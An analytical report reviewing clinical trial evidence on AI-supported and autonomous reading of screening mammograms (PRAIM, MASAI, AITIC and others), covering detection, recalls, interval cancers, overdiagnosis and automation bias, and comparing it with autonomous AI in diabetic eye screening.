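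Radiologists found 204 cancers only after an alert, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. This rate needs no weighting, so it provides a check on the model's estimate of 1.0, and the two are close. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but every examination had a second reader, who might have flagged some of them anyway. The direction of PRAIM's result is therefore credible, but the figure of 17.6% is much less certain.

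Three of the paper's 14 authors worked for Vara, including one of the two corresponding authors, and Vara monitored the software's output throughout. Most of the others came from the University of Lübeck or from screening and radiology centres. The team has published its anonymised data and its code, so others can redo the adjustment. The software had ten updates during the study, three of which replaced the AI models, so PRAIM's result is an average over several versions of the product.

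### MASAI and the roll of a die

MASAI took place at four screening sites in south-west Sweden, and radiologists at one hospital in Malmö read all the examinations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023) that the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the pictures. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group it was. The radiologists did know, but each one rolled a die before a reading session to decide which group's examinations to read.

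In MASAI, the control group had ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a second radiologist read only the examinations with the top score of 10, about 7% of the total, and the few that the software failed to score. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scores were in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Because MASAI tested these measures together, its results can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores or the instruction.

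The team planned a safety check once about 80,000 women had enrolled, and could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, against a usual 5. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that with everyone included, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a statistically significant ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The number of readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues estimate that the reduction in the first 80,000 women saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

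Detection was a secondary outcome of the trial, which mainly aimed to compare interval cancers. Those results came in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,915 of the 105,934 women randomised. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The team had agreed in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, given the work saved. The upper end of the ratio's range, an 18% increase, is just within that margin.

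Science Media Centre Spain's coverage, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), went further and presented the 12% reduction in interval cancers as something the trial had achieved. The rates correspond to roughly 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, and if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The trial is good evidence that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer. An increase of 18%, the worst case within the confidence interval, would mean about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

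The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more serious types. It had 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 in the other group, 38 that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise more advanced against 48, and 43 of the faster-growing biological types against 59. Gommers and colleagues did not test these differences statistically. The lower counts are what one would hope to see, since a programme that catches dangerous cancers earlier should have fewer of them appear between screens.

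### What randomisation settles

In PRAIM, radiologists chose which viewer to use, and unknown reasons for that choice could have affected the result. MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning more than 50,000 women to each group. With groups this large, random assignment balances everything that might affect the result, including things nobody recorded, so the groups can be compared without statistical adjustment. The gain in detection in MASAI is therefore an effect of the AI package and of how radiologists behaved with it, within the limits of chance.

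Randomisation also makes the interval cancers comparable. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to confirm the cancers that screening had found but too short to count those it had missed. Eisemann and colleagues plan to analyse interval cancers after two to three years. That analysis will have to rely on the same weighting, because it will compare the same women, whose radiologists chose which viewer to use.

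MASAI's result may not hold elsewhere. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and its 16 radiologists were mostly experienced. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona breast radiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain and declared no conflict of interest, lists these as reasons for caution, along with the lack of data on ethnicity. PRAIM is stronger on this point because it covered 12 sites, used five makes of machine and did not exclude inexperienced readers. The two studies have different enough weaknesses that their agreement on detection is stronger evidence than either result alone.

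MASAI was also less dependent on a manufacturer. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity paid for it and had no part in the design or analysis. ScreenPoint Medical, the Dutch company that makes the software, gave technical support. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, had served on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers. Another, Solveig Hofvind, heads BreastScreen Norway, which has a research agreement with ScreenPoint.

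### Hungary, Korea and the United States

Three further programmes have reported more cancers with AI, each from a different starting point. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian programme that used AI as an additional reader after ordinary double reading, as GEMINI later did in Scotland. The programme moved from a pilot at one centre to a pilot at several and then to full use, and found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women across the three phases. This design avoids PRAIM's difficulty because ordinary double reading had already missed each additional cancer. As in GEMINI, though, another human reading without AI might have found some of them. The first author worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, the London company that developed the AI.

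The multicentre study AI-STREAM tested AI in Korea's national programme, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. This gain of 0.7 per 1,000 is at least as large as the usual gain from adding a second human reader. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues puts that gain at 0.44 per 1,000, though the comparison is only a rough guide because the figures come from different countries and decades. AI-STREAM matters for programmes without double reading because it shows a benefit when a radiologist reads alone.

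ASSURE is the largest of the studies and the hardest to interpret. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows Effectiveness of Novel AI-Powered Breast Cancer Detection Workflow* (2025) reports that it included over 579,000 women at 109 American sites. *National deployment of AI-driven workflow has equitable impact in breast cancer screening* compares 208,891 women screened with the new workflow with 370,692 screened under the earlier standard of care. Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, so the sites recalled about five more women for each additional cancer detected.

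The new workflow used AI to mark suspicious areas for the first radiologist and also had a breast-imaging radiologist review the examinations that the AI rated as risky. American screening normally has one reader, so part of the gain may come from adding a second. The women were also screened in different periods, and any other changes between those periods, such as in equipment, staff or who attended, would affect the comparison. DeepHealth, which developed the workflow, announced the results with its parent company, RadNet, and Allegretto's *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care* names Edgar Wakelin of DeepHealth as the lead researcher.

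*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose in Denmark with AI, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while the share of women with a false positive fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Recalls rose in ASSURE, stayed level in MASAI and PRAIM, and fell by about a fifth in Denmark. These arrangements differ too much for an average to describe any of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into a single ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advises readers not to use it because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

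### Which additional cancers?

Every gain so far has been in the number of cancers found, and some of those cancers would never have troubled the women who had them. Diagnosing such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. The woman gains nothing from the diagnosis and may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry. Doctors cannot tell which women are overdiagnosed, so researchers have to infer overdiagnosis from statistics.

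Overdiagnosis is most often suspected in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not broken through its wall. Some cases become invasive and others never do. DCIS often appears on a mammogram as tiny specks of calcium, which software is good at spotting. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, an increase of 68%. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and the confidence interval for that increase, from −4% to 21%, includes zero. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore DCIS. Detection of grade 1 invasive cancers, the least aggressive, rose by 30%.

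The results for MASAI's first 80,000 women were similar. The AI group had 60 in situ cancers and 184 invasive ones, compared with 38 and 165 in the control group, so the 41 additional cancers were split almost equally between the two kinds. Lång and colleagues recall that when American clinics adopted an older generation of detection software, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% without a matching rise in invasive ones. False alarms also rose, and the benefits did not justify using the software.

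Both teams raise this problem. Eisemann and colleagues reply that some of the additional DCIS might otherwise have been found later, as invasive interval cancers or at the next screening round, though they don't claim to know how much. They suggest following the women whose radiologists rejected an alert. Those women had suspicious findings that nobody treated, so the number who develop cancer would show how often the AI had been right. Lång and colleagues add that any method with higher sensitivity finds a backlog of cancers when a programme first uses it, and that the numbers should then level off. They also accept that the software may be oversensitive to calcium specks.

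*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, is more optimistic. It argues that MASAI's additional cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is some reassurance about DCIS, but a slow-growing invasive cancer that might never have caused trouble would also be small and not have spread, so the type of cancer at diagnosis can't show whether finding it was a benefit or overdiagnosis.

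In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 over the following two years. If those estimates are right, roughly one in seven of the additional cancers would have appeared before the next screen. The other six would have appeared at the next round, or later, or never. Finding a cancer one round earlier may well save a life, but finding one that would never have appeared can only do harm, and the data don't yet show how many of the additional cancers are of each kind.

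Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity in the trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but this is limited evidence of benefit because finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 and only detection had risen, from 5.0 to 6.4, sensitivity would still have gone from 74% to 78%, about two-thirds of the reported gain. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, reports that sensitivity for in situ cancers alone was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, even though the AI had helped radiologists find more of them. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so those that screening misses rarely come to light as interval cancers and barely lower measured sensitivity.

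If AI brought diagnoses forward, the women in MASAI's AI group should have fewer cancers found at the next screening round than the control group, and fewer advanced cancers in later years. If they have as many, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study both.

### What the radiologists added

In all these programmes, the results reflect the combined work of the software and the radiologists. In PRAIM, which gives the clearest picture of what the radiologists did, they rejected more than half of the alerts they saw. The alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls, and 38% of those women had cancer, compared with 15% of all recalled women. If every alert had led directly to a recall, the recall rate would have been up to 6 per 1,000 higher. Radiologists therefore did much to keep PRAIM's recall rate level by overruling the software, although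 some of the women whose alerts they rejected may prove to have had cancer.

The evidence on whether the software also made radiologists less careful is mixed. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). The difference could reflect automation bias, with radiologists missing cancers because they trusted the tag. But the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of women whose examinations were tagged normal, which is hard to reconcile with careless reading. Radiologists may instead have moved unusual-looking examinations to their usual viewer, which would have shifted some cancers to the control group. The numbers are also small enough that the difference could be due to chance. In MASAI, the false-positive rate was the same in both groups, and Lång and colleagues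 saw no sign of harmful automation bias. They warn that it could grow as radiologists come to trust the software, and PRAIM also covers only the early stages of use.

MASAI shows that one experienced radiologist with AI can read most examinations in place of two. The resulting increase in interval cancers is probably nil and very unlikely to exceed a fifth. This strongly supports removing one reader, but it is much weaker support for removing both, which neither study tried. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7. A single radiologist read each of their examinations, and those readings found six cancers in total. Without them, the AI group would still have had 238 detected cancers, compared with 203 in the control group, but six women would have been sent home with cancers that a radiologist could see.

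## What has been found when AI alone clears low-risk mammograms?

Good joint results, such as those of MASAI and PRAIM, do not show how well the AI would do alone. Suppose a radiologist and an AI miss cancers independently. If each finds 80% of cancers, together they find 96%, because they both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A radiologist who finds 90% and an AI that finds 60% also find 96% together. Removing the radiologist would lower detection by 16 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second.

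Autonomous triage removes radiologists only from the examinations that the AI scores as lowest risk, and researchers can count what radiologists found in those examinations. Eisemann and colleagues repeated PRAIM's main analysis as if nobody had read the examinations that the software tagged normal, deleting every recall and cancer among them from the AI group. Cancer detection in that group was still 16.7% higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%), compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recalls fell to 15% below the control group's.

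This reply is strong because it relies on a count of the AI's errors in the examinations at issue rather than a guess about its ability. But the count depends on how carefully radiologists read those examinations, and in PRAIM many radiologists had already seen the "normal" tag.

### Does the AI's opinion change how radiologists read?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found strong evidence of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from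 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than one would expect of a screening product, so these figures can't be applied directly to a clinic.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with real AI software. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found the first time and found 16 that they had missed. Individual readers changed their verdict from suspicious to normal 168 times, and 57 of those changes were wrong. They changed from normal to suspicious only six times.

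Careless deference explains only part of this. The list contained so many cancers that the readers had become unusually suspicious, and the software, which was calibrated for ordinary screening, moved them back towards ordinary thresholds. Their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. A programme might welcome that shift, but it gains nothing when readers follow the AI into plain errors.

By contrast, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* that radiologists who saw a first reader's marks were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion if it came from an AI rather than a colleague. However, most of those corrections removed false alarms, which does little to help with the cancers AI misses. When the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 of 52 readings.

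Automation bias matters for autonomous triage mainly because it can make clearing examinations look safer than it is. If radiologists trust a "normal" tag, they find fewer of the cancers in tagged examinations, and the AI appears to have made fewer errors. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. If trust in the tag explains the whole gap, readers in the AI group would have found 36 cancers without the tag, instead of 20. The extra 16 amount to 0.06 per 1,000 women, too few to cancel an estimated gain of 1 per 1,000, but they would nearly double the estimated harm from clearing. Counting these cancers more accurately requires radiologists who read without AI.

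### The Córdoba trial

AITIC, a trial at the breast screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, provides that count. The unit applied two reading strategies to the same 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, ScreenPoint's Transpara, the software also used in MASAI, scored examinations from 1 to 10. Those scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

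| | Standard strategy | AI strategy | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | as above |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% | almost none |

The team had set a non-inferiority margin of 5% for both detection and recall. Detection met it easily, but recall did not. The abstract, reproduced in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), states that recall was "not noninferior". The confidence interval for the increase in recalls starts at 9.0%, so the trial is good evidence that recalls rose by more than the team had agreed to tolerate. Some coverage reports the opposite. *Mammography AI approach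 finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) states that recall achieved non-inferiority, and *Breast Imaging in Focus* (Bahl, 2026) adds that the increase was not statistically significant, which the confidence interval rules out. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women than the standard one, or seven for each additional cancer detected.

### Where the gain came from

The AI strategy left low-scoring examinations unread and gave radiologists AI support on the remaining 11,384. Leaving examinations unread can only reduce the number of cancers detected, because an examination that nobody reads can't lead to a recall. The whole gain in detection must therefore have come from the AI support.

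OncoDaily's figures allow the effect of AI clearing to be separated from that of AI-supported reading. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with the AI strategy and 24 only with the standard one. Of those 24, 11 were among the 19,917 examinations that the AI had cleared. The other 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support and passed. AI-supported reading therefore gained 54 cancers and lost 13, a net gain of 41. Clearing lost 11, which leaves the reported difference of 30.

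If the Córdoba programme had cleared the same examinations and read the others as before, it would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a loss of 5.6%. This is slightly more than the trial's 5% margin. Because the estimate rests on only 11 cancers, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. AITIC is good evidence that the combined strategy finds more cancers, but it does not show that clearing meets the margin. The overall detection rate is a poor test of clearing in any case, because the two strategies would have had equal rates even if the AI had cleared 41 women whose cancers standard reading found.

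ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. The 11 exclude another 13 that radiologists missed while using the software, so the like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54. The company also reports that 91% of the cancers missed by the AI strategy had been detected by only one of the two standard readers, which fits 10 of the 11 cancers the AI cleared. These were probably subtle, and a programme with a single reader might have missed about half of them. However, programmes use a second reader to find cancers that the first overlooks. Córdoba's standard strategy made full use of its second reader, since trials.co's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba* describes the double reading as independent and without consensus, which suggests that either radiologist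 could have a woman recalled.

Earlier experience in Córdoba also suggests that the gain came from AI support. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, studied a year in which the unit used AI to support double reading but not to clear mammograms on its own. According to the review by Sossavi and colleagues, detection was 9.0 per 1,000 with AI and 5.8 without, and the recall rate was 6.1% with AI and 5.4% without. The study compared different groups of women at different times, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

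A programme could choose that arrangement and get the benefit of AI support while radiologists still read every examination, so it is the fairest alternative to compare with clearing. Reading the 19,917 cleared examinations twice would have required 39,834 more readings by AI-supported radiologists, or about 3,600 per cancer if they had found all 11 cancers. At Norway's median of 25 seconds per reading, that is about 25 hours of radiologist time per cancer, and probably more for the type of examination that nearly half of the Córdoba women had, which takes longer to read.

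### Tomosynthesis is a separate case

Digital breast tomosynthesis combines X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast, which can reveal cancers that overlapping tissue would hide. In AITIC, 13,968 women had tomosynthesis and 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography. AI reduced the workload by similar amounts, 65.5% with tomosynthesis and 62.1% with mammography. Cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points with mammography, but both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

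Of the 11 cancers missed because AI cleared the examination, nine were on tomosynthesis. The table compares the examinations AI cleared in AITIC with the low-scoring examinations in PRAIM and MASAI, all of which radiologists read. The AITIC totals are approximate because they are calculated from rounded workload reductions.

| Low-scoring examinations | Number | Cancers that radiologists found | Per 10,000 |
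|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, mammography | 262,055 | 45 | 1.7 |
| MASAI, first 80,000 women, AI group | 30,464 | 6 | 2.0 |
| AITIC, mammography | about 10,760 | 2 | 1.9 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | about 9,150 | 9 | 9.8 |

The three mammography figures are similar despite differences in software, country and reading method, although a figure based on two cancers is very uncertain. The tomosynthesis figure is about five times as high. If the type of image made no difference, a split as uneven as nine to two would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

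A simulation from Malmö supports the idea that tomosynthesis is riskier to clear. According to the review by Sossavi and colleagues, Dahlblom and colleagues applied the same version of Transpara to 14,772 tomosynthesis examinations and cleared only those scoring 3 or less, about half. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000, a loss of six cancers, or about 8 per 10,000 cleared examinations. This rate of loss was nearly the same as in Córdoba, even though the threshold was much stricter. Radiologists may see faint cancers in the slices that the software cannot yet recognise. Whatever the reason, evidence that AI can safely clear mammograms should not count as evidence that it can safely clear tomosynthesis examinations.

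The Córdoba group's earlier simulation had more favorable results. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that AI could have removed over 70% of nearly 16,000 past examinations from radiologists' lists, with either type of image, without reducing sensitivity.

### What happened to the women whom the AI cleared?

Every woman in AITIC had her mammograms read by a human. The standard readers found the cancers of the 11 women in the cleared group who had the disease, so nobody knows how long diagnosis would have been delayed if no human had read their mammograms. Some of the cancers might have appeared within months and others at the next screening round two years later. Interval cancers can't be compared between the strategies either, because every woman had both, and the registered outcomes do not include interval cancers.

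Some of the women the AI cleared will have had cancers that everyone missed, and data from elsewhere allow a rough estimate of how many. In Norway's archive of a million examinations, the 70% that the AI cleared included 34.5% of the interval cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers with an AI that used the same low-risk band of 1 to 7. The AI marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11, and it apparently scored the other 19, or 41%, as low risk. If Córdoba has about 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, as in the worked example earlier, about 60 women in the trial would develop one. At these rates, the AI would have cleared 20 to 25 of them.

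Letting AI clear mammograms alone would not have left those 20 to 25 women worse off than standard double reading did, because two radiologists also cleared their examinations. The harm from AI clearing is limited to cancers that radiologists would have found. But a hospital reviewing its interval cancers will find these mixed with cancers that radiologists would also have missed, and it will have trouble telling the two apart once radiologists no longer read the examinations.

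AITIC also provides little evidence about how radiologists behave when the AI's decision is final. The radiologists reading for the AI strategy presumably knew that colleagues were reading every examination without AI, so no woman depended on them alone. The women had all signed a consent form, and the trial excluded those with breast implants or symptoms. The trial's researchers think further safeguards are necessary before a programme leaves examinations unread by a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes them calling for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

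### How many examinations can AI clear?

The Norwegian archive is large enough to show how the number of cancers lost grows as AI clears more examinations. The table uses figures from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. The table's last column shows how many more examinations are cleared per additional cancer lost, compared with the row above.

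| Share cleared | Cancers lost that screening had found | Interval cancers in the cleared group | Additional examinations cleared per additional cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 460 |

When AI alone clears the lowest-scoring half of examinations, very few cancers are missed. Raising the share cleared from 50% to 70% adds examinations in which missed cancers are ten times as frequent as in the first half. At 70%, one cancer is missed per 6,700 cleared examinations overall, but one per 2,400 among those added. A programme choosing a threshold should look at the rate among the added examinations, because those are the ones it could decide to keep reading.

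Smaller simulations can easily show no missed cancers. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* summarises a 2020 simulation by Dembrower and colleagues of 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. They concluded that AI alone could handle many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. In an American simulation included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, Yala and colleagues set the threshold just low enough that AI missed none of the cancers radiologists had found in one set of examinations. On new examinations, AI missed one of 173 such cancers.

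In that review's pooled triage studies, detection was 2% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 2% lower to 7% higher) and recalls were 11% lower. The pooled result is weak evidence for letting AI clear examinations alone, because it includes MASAI, where a radiologist read every examination, and designs in which AI also recalled women with high scores. In the two simulations where AI only cleared examinations, from Malmö and the United States, fewer cancers were detected. The largest gain in detection, from 3.69 to 5.43 cancers per 1,000, came from a Turkish study in which AI also made recalls. The researchers in that study chose the AI's threshold using the same examinations on which they tested it, which tends to inflate the result.

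Simulations also get recalls wrong. They usually keep the radiologists' original decisions on the examinations that remain, so clearing the others can only remove false alarms. In AITIC, where radiologists read the remaining examinations afresh, recalls went up. One reason may be that radiologists become more suspicious when a list contains many cancers, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* observed. In the examinations the AI strategy left for them, radiologists found 20 cancers per 1,000, about three times the usual rate. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, since recalls did not rise with tomosynthesis. The AI's marks may also have contributed.

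There is no accepted way to set a rule-out threshold, as Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They propose comparing the reduction in caseload with the risks at different thresholds, and apply the idea to 114,229 American mammograms.

### Letting AI decide only when it is certain

Decision referral, the scheme with a low and a high threshold, is meant to limit the risk by leaving examinations with doubtful scores between the two to a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, written largely by researchers at Vara, tested this scheme on past German examinations, and AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results.

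| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist without AI | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the two combined were better than either alone. This is possible because an AI's errors are concentrated among examinations with mid-range scores, where decision referral does not use its classification. In the larger test set, the AI could have cleared 63% of examinations as normal. The rise in sensitivity came from the high-scoring examinations, where the AI caught cancers that the radiologist had missed. As in AITIC, it can't have come from clearing examinations.

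A Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues, also included in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, had two radiologists read the mammograms in the middle risk group. Cancer detection fell slightly, from 6.91 to 6.81 per 1,000, and recalls fell from 2.53% to 2.06%. Verboom and colleagues tested a similar strategy, called hybrid reading, in which AI decides only when it is confident. This more cautious approach reduced radiologists' workload by 38%, compared with 64% in AITIC.

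When software is "certain" that an examination is normal, this may mean only that it gave the examination a very low score. PRAIM, for example, uses the score as the software's estimate of confidence. But a cancer that leaves no visible trace also gets a low score. In the lowest-scoring half of the Norwegian examinations, where the software should have been most certain, 342 women later had an interval cancer.

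## How did eye and chest screening come to use AI without a human reader?

For more than a decade, Scotland has let software clear photographs of healthy eyes without a person looking at them. The photographs check for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes makes the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, leak or become blocked. The disease can cause blindness but has no early symptoms, so health services regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. The United States has allowed AI to detect the same disease without a doctor since 2018.

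The American product, IDx-DR, had to pass a specially designed trial before clinics could use it. Scotland mainly compared its software with decisions that human graders had already made in routine screening. The evidence that breast programmes now have is much closer to Scotland's.

### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) describes the American trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues ran and the manufacturer, IDx, funded. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took four images of each person after four hours of training. The software checked the quality of the images, then reported whether the person had more than mild retinopathy, the stage at which a specialist should examine them.

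Every participant was also due to have a better test, in which a specialist photographer dilated their pupils, took three-dimensional photographs of a much larger area of the retina, and scanned its layers. Three experienced readers graded the photographs without knowing the AI's result. An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the data were final. This design avoids the verification bias that affects most breast studies, because the better test did not depend on what the AI had found.

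Of the 819 people with usable results from both tests, 198 had more than mild disease, and the AI detected 173 of them. The published estimates are 87.2% for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and 90.7% for specificity (88.3% to 92.7%). The paper's abstract presents 85% as a target that the AI's sensitivity exceeded, but the confidence interval extends below 85%. The formal test was whether sensitivity was above 75%.

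The AI cleared 581 people, and 25 of them had more than mild disease, a rate of 430 per 10,000. In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 mammograms that the software had tagged normal. The eye trial had deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, which raised its rate, but such a rate would still be unacceptable in breast screening. It is easier to accept in eye screening because most of the missed disease was not urgent. The AI detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

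The alternative to IDx-DR was also much worse. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations, so IDx-DR offered a test to many people who would otherwise have had none. Ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies that used the same grading standard. In a European breast programme, by contrast, autonomous triage replaces two radiologists.

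An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where experts judged the same images as the AI. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower figure partly to its better reference photographs, which could reveal disease that the AI's images did not show. Breast studies that count only the cancers radiologists found on the same mammograms are closer to the laboratory test, and can overstate the AI's sensitivity in the same way.

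### Images that the AI could not grade

In the trial, 33 of the 852 people with a complete reference grading got no result from the AI, even after repeated attempts and eye drops to dilate their pupils. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. The published sensitivity excludes all 33, so it measures the performance of the software rather than of the whole service. A clinic that sent everyone without a result to a specialist would catch 183 of the 208 people with more than mild disease (88%), while a clinic that did nothing for them would catch 173 (83%).

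Later products have not removed this problem. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the company's rival system gave a result for 245 of 256 patients at an Israeli hospital clinic. That is about the same proportion as in the IDx-DR trial, although AEYE's system did it without eye drops.

In later tests, IDx-DR's measured accuracy depended heavily on the definition of disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded images from routine diabetes care. The software's sensitivity was 91% on one grading scale and 68% on another. For sight-threatening disease, it was about 62% to 64%, far below the trial's figure.

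The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The product is now called LumineticsCore. Head Topics' *New Hampshire FQHC Deploys AI for Diabetes Eye Screening* describes a rural health centre's pilot of it, which runs until December 2028 and aims to screen at least half of the centre's diabetic patients who are due an eye examination. The pilot can count the people it reaches. It can also count false alarms, because staff refer patients with a positive result to an ophthalmologist. It will not measure how much disease the AI misses unless the patients the AI clears also have another examination.

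### Scotland's audit of routine screening

Scotland's software, iGradingM, is older and simpler. It checks that an image is clear and shows the right part of the retina, then looks for small dot-like bleeds and microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are usually the earliest visible sign of retinopathy. If it finds either, or if the image is poor, a human grades the photographs. This rule is so cautious that it sends about half of patients with healthy eyes to human graders.

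The developers first tested the software against a separate reference grading on 6,722 patients in Grampian. Of 330 patients with more than mild disease, the software picked out 323 and the human graders 327. Before introducing the software nationally, the screening programme asked for an audit in other areas. For *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) ran the software on images of 33,535 consecutive patients whom graders in Glasgow and Fife had already assessed.

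The software would have cleared 12,185 patients, or 36.3%. Human graders had wanted earlier follow-up or further examination for 127 of them. Seven senior ophthalmologists reviewed these cases, mixed in with other images. At least five of the seven agreed that the software was wrong in 37 cases and right in 63, and they reached no consensus on the other 27. The software would therefore have wrongly cleared between 30 and 53 of every 10,000 patients it cleared, depending on whether the cases without consensus count as errors.

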